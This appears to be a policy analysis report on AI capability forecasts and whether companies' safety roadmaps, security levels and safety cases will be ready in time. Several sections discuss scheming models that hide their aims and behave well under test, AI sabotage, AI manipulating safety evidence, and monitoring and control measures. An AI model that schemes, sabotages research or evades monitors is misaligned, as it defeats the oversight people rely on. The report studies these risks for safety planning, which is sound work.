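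Kokotajlo estimated in August that the uplift was 2 and that the Automated Coder would arrive when it reached 20. He put the doubling time of the uplift minus 1 at five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The group's analysis of Anthropic staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to other researchers' sense of the pace. The forecast therefore moves by six months when the doubling time changes by a month and a half, and the doubling time is itself estimated largely from self-reports and judgement.

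### How past forecasts have fared

Past forecasts have been wrong by large margins in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of what its authors could measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. By August, their group also judged that the scenario had wrongly predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026.

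Then METR's November report appeared to show that progress was ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most for automated research. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

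Other forecasters also underestimated the speed of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would in most cases require a breakthrough that broke the trend. A later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, predicted that the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

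Forecasters also underestimated how quickly models would improve at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that an earlier study by the same researchers predicted a time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the model does so well on the test.

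*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that the fast trend since 2024 would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing power. That prediction is still unresolved.

These misses suggest using wide ranges, but they give no reason to move every forecast in the same direction. Even well-informed forecasters moved their medians by one to three years within a few months. In August, Lifland still thought his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than his model's date of December 2028. By November, he expected AI to take over all AI research in 2027.

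### The sceptics' case

The most detailed objection to the aggressive forecasts uses data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares benchmark horizons with how AI performs on researchers' real tasks. At 80% success, Naam estimates the real horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's data gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, and that the gap is growing.

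Part of the gap is expected because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If the gap stayed the same size, it would delay the forecasts but not refute them. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. That would move the extrapolation's April 2027 date to around the end of 2028, which is a moderate forecast rather than an aggressive one. The delay would be longer if real-world horizons also grow more slowly, as Naam argues.

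Either side can find support in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, this suggests that the length of task agents could complete at those success rates at least doubled in seven months. That is fast enough for a moderate forecast, but it doesn't establish a doubling every four months. OpenAI also found that success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, and that people remained central to the work.

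Sceptics also doubt that skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify answers, and might not extend to other work. METR's newest results support this doubt. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

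In reply, aggressive forecasters can point to signs of progress in research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth trying. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts. Fist and Khan describe an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which its models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given similar time improved it by 23%. Both results come from tasks with a score to optimise, so they are only a partial answer to the sceptics. It is also unclear how much judgement automated research needs, since fast, cheap experiments may make up for choosing them less well.

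The evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. Growth that depends on spending can continue only while budgets keep rising, whereas AI that improves AI research could make progress faster and faster. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which is driving the speed-up. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic complains that METR's report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

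In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as the newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. Even if he is right, the aggressive forecasts could still be correct, because AI could automate AI research while still falling short of people in many other fields.

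## What must be ready at each level of capability, and how long does it take to build?

Forecasts of AI capabilities differ by decades, so a company might prefer to plan without a date. It can promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that if they aren't ready, it will stop and build them. Many AI companies have written safety policies around such if-then commitments. But some safeguards take years to build, so a company has to start on them long before it knows when it will need them.

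### A promise that seems to need no forecast

*Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) traces these commitments to early 2023, when METR, where Painter leads the policy team, developed the idea with advisers such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They wanted each developer to say which capabilities it could not safely handle if its models had them today. Each of these capabilities becomes a red line. For a model that can help novices make biological weapons, for example, the company needs strong assurance that the model will refuse, and enough security that nobody can steal it and train the refusals away. If a company isn't ready when its model reaches a red line, it halts further development until it is.

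Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky made the general case for such policies in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The commitments he described included delaying development when safeguards are not ready in time. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had signed a pledge to write such policies, first made at a summit in Seoul. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

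Much of the appeal is that people who disagree about timelines can accept the same policy. Painter argues that people who think dangerous capabilities are far away, or nonsense, have no reason to object, because if they are right the policy never requires anything. He has also seen such policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realise that unfinished safety work could one day delay their next model.

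The commitment removes the need for forecasting only if the company will actually halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who was at the company by then, advocated the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments an error.

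Even a company that keeps its promise to halt needs to forecast when its models will reach each capability level. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build, and the company starts only when a test shows that its model has reached the level that requires it. The company must then halt for two years. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise is least believable for the safeguards that take longest to build. To avoid halting, the company has to start two years before its model reaches that level, which requires predicting when that will happen.

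### How early a warning must come

A company can also use an earlier trigger, a test that gives warning while the danger is still some way off. The distance between the warning and the danger is the buffer. Its size can be expressed in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms:

buffer needed = (growth per year)^(lead time in years)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold a year at the normal pace and 81-fold at double the pace. If a safeguard takes two years to build, work on it must start before effective compute is within a factor of 81 of the danger level at the normal pace, or within a factor of about 6,600 at double the pace. A model that far below the danger level would probably show few signs of the dangerous capability, so a test could hardly detect it.

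Anthropic's earlier policy had a sixfold buffer, which on the same figures gives about ten months' warning at the normal pace and five at double that pace. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed figure with more general requirements, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be.

In a 2024 essay on Anthropic's safety goals, Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group there, wrote that the strongest protections could need long lead times and that a test causes problems if it triggers too early or too late. He argued that good forecasts of both dangers and safeguards would turn the design of buffers "from guesswork to reasonably confident science". He also wanted tests for each safety level to be ready one level ahead, even though they would seem premature.

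Under Anthropic's current policy, its threshold for automated research can count as met when the company expects the doubled pace of progress but has not yet observed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast should give more warning than waiting for a model to pass a test. But Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or when it expects them, so outsiders can't tell how much more warning this gives. Anthropic also said that it was still evaluating the implications.

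### The thresholds in Anthropic's policy

For each of the policy's four thresholds, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve current protections, including filters on model use, controls on access, and rewards for people who find ways past the filters | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, by using the model or stealing it |
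| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of at least the current strength to more uses; brief policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security roughly at RAND's level SL4 |
| AI with wide access and some skill at deception could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on the overall risk | A strong argument that the AI won't carry out such sabotage |
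| AI fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security research, monitor all critical AI development, assess alignment systematically, improve attacks on its own safeguards, and publish reviewed risk reports | A strong argument covering attackers backed by top-tier states, company insiders and the AI itself, with security roughly at SL4 |

Anthropic says it expects to achieve its plan whatever its competitors do, but cannot commit to following its recommendations by itself because it sees a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

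The two standards differ more at some thresholds than at others. For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard, though it gives no guarantee. It states no such expectation for new weapons or automated research, where the standard would probably mean SL4. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. Its plan to complete "moonshot" security projects commits it to exploring unusual methods, but not to reaching any particular level of security.

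The stricter standard applies to Anthropic in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay development until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

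OpenAI and Google DeepMind also considered their competitors in the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI said it might adjust these requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL4 for AI that could fully automate the work of a Google AI research team, but presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole field.

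### Security against the best-resourced states

The levels come from a 2024 report by the research institute RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. SL3 should stop criminal hacking groups. SL4 should stop most operations by the most capable states, and SL5 should stop even their few top-priority operations.

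Anthropic recommends that, once AI automates research, a developer be able to argue that even attackers backed by top-tier states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It estimates that this would take roughly SL4. SL4 is by definition not enough to stop such a state if stealing the model is one of its top priorities. The right level therefore depends on how badly a state would want the model, which nobody can test in advance.

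Bowman said that for early human-level AI, Anthropic would need security against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, which is close to SL4. He called this roughly the most the company could do without heavily interfering with its research and products. Painter notes that people dispute whether a company can keep a determined state out at all, or only for a time. How much the work disrupts research also depends on the company's size. Some frontier developers had fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that the whole team might have to stop its research to build the security.

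Anthropic's policy sets no date for SL4, and estimates of how long it would take remain informal. For comparison, in February 2026 Anthropic set itself an easier goal, to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October, under eight months later and almost three months early. That was a software project, and the company could test its results against its own records. Security against states also involves hardware, suppliers and staff, and undetected attacks leave no records to test against.

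Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that protect the weights better (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident.

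### Evidence that a model is not hiding its aims

The other slow task is showing that a model isn't scheming, the term researchers use for secretly pursuing aims of its own. A scheming model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely. It cited the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way the company trained the models in question, and its direct assessment of them. None of these four reasons is conclusive, and Anthropic said that two of them made such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". If a model did have such hidden aims, Anthropic thought it only somewhat likely that other protections would prevent a catastrophe.

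The four reasons together are weaker evidence if the same problem could undermine more than one of them. Suppose each cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. If they are independent, the odds fall 81-fold. If two of them rely on tests that the model can recognise, those two may count as only one, and the odds fall 27-fold. Anthropic lists limitations of its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

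Part of this work can start years ahead. Bowman hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would supply some of the strongest evidence. He also wanted the company to keep draft safety cases that show which evidence is still missing. But researchers can collect the final evidence only once the model exists. At the automated research threshold, AI may have done much of the research behind the safety case, so Anthropic recommends checking whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

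### Greenblatt's case against relying on safety cases

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI companies were unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases in time. Such a case must show, thoroughly enough for outsiders to audit, that a company is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. As an example of the standard, he suggested a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If a company built Top-Expert-Dominating AI within four years, he put its chance of making such a case at under 20%.

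His first premise is that the case would very likely need SL5, because top-priority state operations would target AI of this kind. He thought no company was likely to reach SL5 within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

The second is that nobody could rule out scheming with enough confidence. Even if the model's design, the experiments and its behaviour all looked favourable, which he considered unlikely, he might still see a 3% chance that it was scheming. Reducing 3% to 0.25% requires a twelvefold reduction. The most promising source of that reduction is AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model so that it can't do serious harm even if it tries. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that control couldn't feasibly provide a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive, and about a 25% chance that it couldn't provide a fourfold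 one.

AI may speed up the safety work itself. Greenblatt allowed for a year with AI that triples the pace of research and a year with AI that multiplies it by ten. If delays and other difficulties remove half the benefit, a company gains about six extra years of work. But about five of those years come from the stronger AI, and the company would first need good evidence that this AI wasn't sabotaging the research.

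Others may find his standard too strict or his estimate of scheming too high. Greenblatt had some sympathy for a 1% limit, and he thought a case for 5% would be more feasible but would probably still need SL5. The estimate of scheming matters more for the second premise. Someone four times as optimistic would be left with a 0.75% chance instead of 3% and would need only a threefold reduction, which control could probably provide even on Greenblatt's figures. The security premise would still hold, but it would be weaker if theft mattered less than he assumed, for example because a stolen model saved a foreign state little time.

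Greenblatt also expected companies to continue without such a case, because completing one would require a pause of many years, which would end their ability to compete. He didn't think a company notably more responsible than its competitors should usually pause, since it could use its models to reduce the risk from others. He therefore preferred research that would reveal danger or improve safeguards over tests that could support a safety case but whose failure wouldn't change what anyone did.

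His four years run until January 2029, so it is too early to say whether he was right about security, but events have supported his prediction about competition. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it gave much the same reason for not committing to the stricter standard on its own. Its six-week delay also fits his expectation that responsible companies would slow down only briefly.

The politics have changed more than he expected. In 2025 he observed that few companies had officially said slowing down for safety might ever be good. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Amodei called for rules that block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such rules would turn the if-then commitment into law. If they applied to every serious competitor,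 a company could halt without falling behind.

### When the standard matters more than the forecast

Suppose the readiness figures for the invented company in the earlier example refer to SL4, and the company finds its own plan easier to achieve than SL4 but SL5 much harder. Ben still expects automated research early, Maria expects it late, and Anna is in between.

| Standard | Chance of being ready in early 2027, mid-2029 and 2033 | Ben's chance of being late | Anna's | Maria's |
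|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own plan | 60%, 90%, 99% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| SL4 | 20%, 70%, 95% | 57.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| SL5 | 2%, 20%, 60% | 87% | 72.5% | 57% |

If Anna tolerates a 25% chance of being late, she judges the company adequate by its own plan but inadequate by SL4. By SL5, the company is inadequate under all three forecasts. Switching from Maria's forecast to Ben's raises the chance of being late for SL4 by 40 percentage points, but switching from the company's plan to SL5 raises the chance of being late under Anna's forecast by more than 57 points.

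Mowshowitz would hold Anthropic to the industry standard. He argues that because Anthropic describes that standard as what it would take to keep everyone safe, anything less is "by construction, insufficient". Anthropic says that no company can keep the risk low across the industry alone, and it doesn't claim that its own plan would do so. The industry standard is therefore the right one for judging whether people will be safe. Anthropic's own plan is useful for the narrower question of whether the company has done what it said it would.

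Standards can also change shortly before they apply. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the attackers that its next security level had to stop. Eight days later it announced that it had implemented that level. It reasoned that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get past a model's filters than to steal the model, and that the few employees able to steal it added little risk. This reasoning may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready under the earlier wording.

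## Do companies' safety plans keep pace with their own forecasts?

Anthropic publishes a forecast and a schedule of safety goals on the same page, which makes it the easiest company to check. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. Anthropic expects to have accomplished "most of the goals" by then. It logs each change to the schedule and usually gives a reason.

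A reader can ask whether Anthropic has met its goals so far, whether the deadlines for its remaining goals are early enough for its own forecast, and whether meeting every goal would make its safety progress adequate. The answers can differ, because a company that sets itself easy goals can meet them without making adequate progress.

### The goals since February 2026

The table covers every goal on the roadmap from February to November 24, 2026. As of November 24, the roadmap had last changed on October 19. The last two columns take each goal as Anthropic wrote it and assume that the company finishes open goals exactly on their target dates. "Early 2027" means January to March.

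| Goal | First target date | Changes | Status on November 24, 2026 | Ready in early 2027? | Ready in mid-2029 or 2033? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two project goals replaced it | Complete by April 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | No follow-up goal | Complete March 29 | Report only | Report only; no date for new practices |
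| Mock secure research environment, phase 1 | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved" | Prototype only | Prototype; no date for full use |
| Prototype that traces outputs to a model's weights | September 30, 2026 | New name | Complete | Yes | Yes |
| Policy roadmap | July 1, 2026 | None | Complete | Yes | Yes |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution (alignment) | October 1, 2026 | New wording in July | Retired October 19 | No goal left to judge | No goal left to judge |
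| Internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | None | Complete October 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | Yes, with 0–3 months to spare | Yes |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | Yes, with 0–3 months to spare | Yes |
| Security hardening | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open | No, 3–6 months late | Yes |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | New in October | Open | Yes | Yes |
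| Policy framework on the pace of AI | January 15, 2027 | New in October | Open | Yes, unless the threshold comes before mid-January | Yes |

If the threshold comes in mid-2029, the security hardening could run two years late and still be in time.

### Has Anthropic met its goals?

Seven of the twelve goals had either come due or finished early by November 24. Anthropic counts six as complete and retired the seventh.

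The first two goals were easy, and neither required a working protection. One was to pick some security projects and begin them. The other was to write an internal report on "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no record of a customer's use, which makes misuse harder to detect. Each goal had a deadline only six weeks away, and Anthropic records in its archive of *Previous goals* that it was "highly confident" of both. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had met them.

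The report was meant to lead to further goals, but in May Anthropic decided not to set any. It said it had begun a major project to improve data retention for certain future models and that other internal processes would keep the project moving. That may be true, but outsiders no longer have a target date to check it against.

The mock secure environment is the only goal whose date Anthropic has moved. The project is meant to show how the company would work under extreme security, including isolated networks, and how much productivity it would lose. The first phase was an inventory of the components needed, with rough costs and timelines. Ten days before the May 15 deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30 because it judged that the same people would do more for safety by speeding up the general hardening. The task was planned for six weeks and took six months. By October, Anthropic had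 finished the inventory and gone beyond the goal by building prototype environments, but it had given little attention to physical security, which the project was also supposed to simulate.

The other project guards against an attacker who secretly alters a model after training. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company now signs all the output its models produce for internal use, and has found one very rare and harmless fault by doing so.

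Anthropic's goal for red-teaming, or attacking its own safeguards to find their weaknesses, was harder. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could match the outsiders it rewards for finding such weaknesses, because doing so was a research problem, but it met the goal early.

The alignment goal went worst. It is named after Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. The company planned to keep the public version current, check a representative sample of its training data against it, assess its models' behaviour using interpretability, and "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models are aligned. It retired the goal on October 19, which was 18 days after the target date. It had kept the document up to date and was using interpretability in its assessments, but it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than planned.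 It had also stopped routinely checking the training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

That result could mean that the training data are consistent with the Constitution, or that both kinds of review overlook the same problems. The goal covered only inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so meeting it would not rule out the second explanation. Anthropic's confidence levels were also a poor guide to the outcome. In February, it had moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the alignment assessment and high confidence in the rest, but the interpretability work seems to have gone well, while the red-teaming fell short.

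Anthropic says it will strive not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it cannot carry them out. It said it retired this goal because it wants time to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective. Outsiders can't check whether trouble carrying out the goal mattered more. Anthropic had already loosened the same goal once, though it called that change a clarification. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Since July, the 90 days begin only when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which may be much later.

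GovAI points out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The goals are not "hard commitments", though Anthropic accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it. Its Risk Reports are supposed to include a regular review of changes to the roadmap, including any failures to meet goals. Anthropic promised this in the February 2026 report, which had nothing to review because it was the first. The August report was the first with any changes to review, and Anthropic retired the alignment goal two months later. Anthropic promised a report every three to six months, so the next should appear by mid-February 2027. By Anthropic's own forecast, automated research may already have arrived by then.

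### Are the dates early enough for Anthropic's forecast?

Anthropic's schedule is formally consistent with its forecast, because Anthropic promises only "most" of the goals by early 2027. The goals it names are the moonshot projects, red-teaming and automated attack investigations, the policy roadmap, full internal monitoring, and consistent alignment audits. It does not name the security hardening against theft and tampering, which has a target date three to six months after the earliest date Anthropic thinks automated research could arrive.

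The January goals have little slack. If they slipped by four and a half months, as the mock secure environment did, Anthropic would reach them in mid-May. The environment was delayed because Anthropic chose to prioritize other work, so the delay does not show that the company underestimates how long its work takes. But a company with many goals and limited staff may have to make such choices again.

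Full monitoring was also a long way off when Anthropic set the goal. According to its February Risk Report, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Anthropic's coding tool produced, for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week, which other models filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks, so coverage was a bigger weakness than detection. The January goal calls for central records of all critical AI development, with AI analysing them for threats from people and from models. In the heading for this goal, Anthropic writes of "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state, which a partial system could satisfy, but elsewhere on the page it expects to be "achieving" that state by early 2027, which might require more than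 a partial system.

Whether it is reasonable to finish the hardening in July depends on how likely the threshold is to arrive early. Suppose the hardening has no chance of being ready if the threshold arrives in early 2027 and a 95% chance if it arrives later. By the break-even formula, a reader who tolerates a 25% chance of lateness should reject the schedule if the probability of an early 2027 arrival is above 21%. A reader who tolerates 10% should reject it if that probability is above about 5%. Someone could call an early arrival "plausible" at either probability, so the word doesn't settle whether the schedule is acceptable.

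This calculation may already be out of date. Anthropic declared its threshold met on November 10, 2026. If automated research arrived that day, the monitoring and attack-investigation goals were not due for another seven weeks, the hardening was not due for more than seven months, and there was no dated alignment goal. Two weeks later, the roadmap still gave the early-2027 forecast and the same target dates.

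Anthropic can reply that it made the declaration partly in anticipation, and that its policy, as GovAI describes it, commits it to pursue the relevant roadmap goals at that point, not to have completed them. The declaration therefore breaks no promise. But it removes most of the margin the January goals appeared to have. Unless Anthropic completed those goals early, some of the protections it planned for automated research were not in place when it declared the threshold met.

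Full automation may also be the wrong event to plan for. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it. If the danger begins with that speed-up, the measures have to be ready sooner than a forecast of full automation implies.

### Would meeting every goal be enough?

Mowshowitz thinks not, because the goals do not address the central danger. He agrees that a company needs protection against theft, misuse and models with bad aims. But he most fears that automated research will rapidly make models more capable, so that they suddenly become able to outwit the people overseeing them. He sees nothing in the plan that gives confidence that Anthropic is ready for that.

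He was writing about the original goals. In October Anthropic added a goal that addresses speed directly, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, because it said automated research could advance faster than both governance and safety measures. This answers part of the objection, but only as a proposal for policymakers. Anthropic could also meet the goal without one, since it has promised to publish either a proposal or its reasons for not making one.

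The earlier policy goal had a similar limit. Anthropic met it by publishing the *Advanced AI Framework* in June (Anthropic, 2026), but the rules it proposes protect nobody until a government adopts them. The framework's tests for which developers the rules should cover include whether they train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and whether they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

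For its hardening goal, Anthropic aims to complete only a "strong majority" of its list of improvements, though it writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". If the weakest link is among the unfinished items, an attacker can still exploit it. The public goal also doesn't specify a security level, so completing it would not show that Anthropic had reached the roughly SL4 protection it recommends for the whole industry at this threshold.

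A strong safeguard can also be missing from some platforms. In August Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not been running on platforms where contractors chat with its models to provide feedback. The gap lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that this had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and said it now thought other unknown gaps like this were more likely. Better red-teaming would not have found the problem, because Anthropic's goal measures how well the filters resist attack when they are on.

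The alignment part of Anthropic's roadmap has shrunk while the company's own estimate of the risk has risen. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In October, it retired its only dated alignment goal. In November, the roadmap page still described the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low", in a passage dated February 22. Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment but has published no target for how much better those assessments must be by the time AI automates research.

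GovAI is more favourable to the roadmap as a whole. Its researchers at first disliked the policy that introduced it, mainly because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but they came to think concrete near-term goals make the company's plans easier to judge. They also suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals. This would be useful when Anthropic is unsure which goals to set, because if it dropped an alignment goal, it would still have to show that the work continues.

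### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic can be criticized over its dates in a way that a company without dates cannot. In early 2026, GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt roadmaps too, which suggests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no equivalent at the time. Both had safety frameworks, but these tie safeguards to capability levels rather than dates. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, governance bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Outsiders can check afterwards whether the companies followed these procedures, but can't tell from them when the safeguards will be ready.

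OpenAI has at least given one of the two dates, its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. Its safety measures for such a system should be ready by then, because that is when OpenAI is trying to have the system built. A measure that takes two years had to begin by March 2026. Anthropic gave itself a little over 16 months for its security hardening. If OpenAI needed as long for similar work, it had to start by October or November 2026. It may well have done so, but outsiders can't tell from the frameworks alone.

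In September 2026 OpenAI also published a post on safety cases for training. Requiring a safety case before a training run could protect better than a list of dated goals, because an inadequate case would delay the run. But the safety case's due date would then move with the run, and outsiders would learn little about whether the evidence will be ready by March 2028. The requirement's adequacy would depend on how strong an argument OpenAI requires, who reviews it, and whether the company would hold back a run while its rivals continued.

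Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL4 security for automated research, which is a more definite standard than Anthropic's hardening goal. But the company has given no public date for reaching SL4, so outsiders cannot check whether it would be ready in time, whichever forecast they use. If reaching SL4 takes two years, Google DeepMind would have to start by early 2025 to be ready for automated research in early 2027, or by mid-2027 to be ready for it in mid-2029. A public start date, or a target date for completing even part of the work, would show which of those dates it is preparing for.

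## How would anyone notice that capabilities have outrun the plan?

A company that bases its safety schedule on a forecast of AI progress needs a signal that alerts people when progress is faster than forecast, early enough to change the schedule. The signal also has to be hard to set off by accident, because people who have stopped work for a false alarm will be slower to stop for the next alarm.

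### Anthropic's test for doubled progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a threshold for automated research as its signal. The company reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automating AI research.

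Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models while AI was contributing little to the research. It need only be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, but the trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

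In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year because computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Gains multiply, so two normal years of progress in one year would increase effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9).

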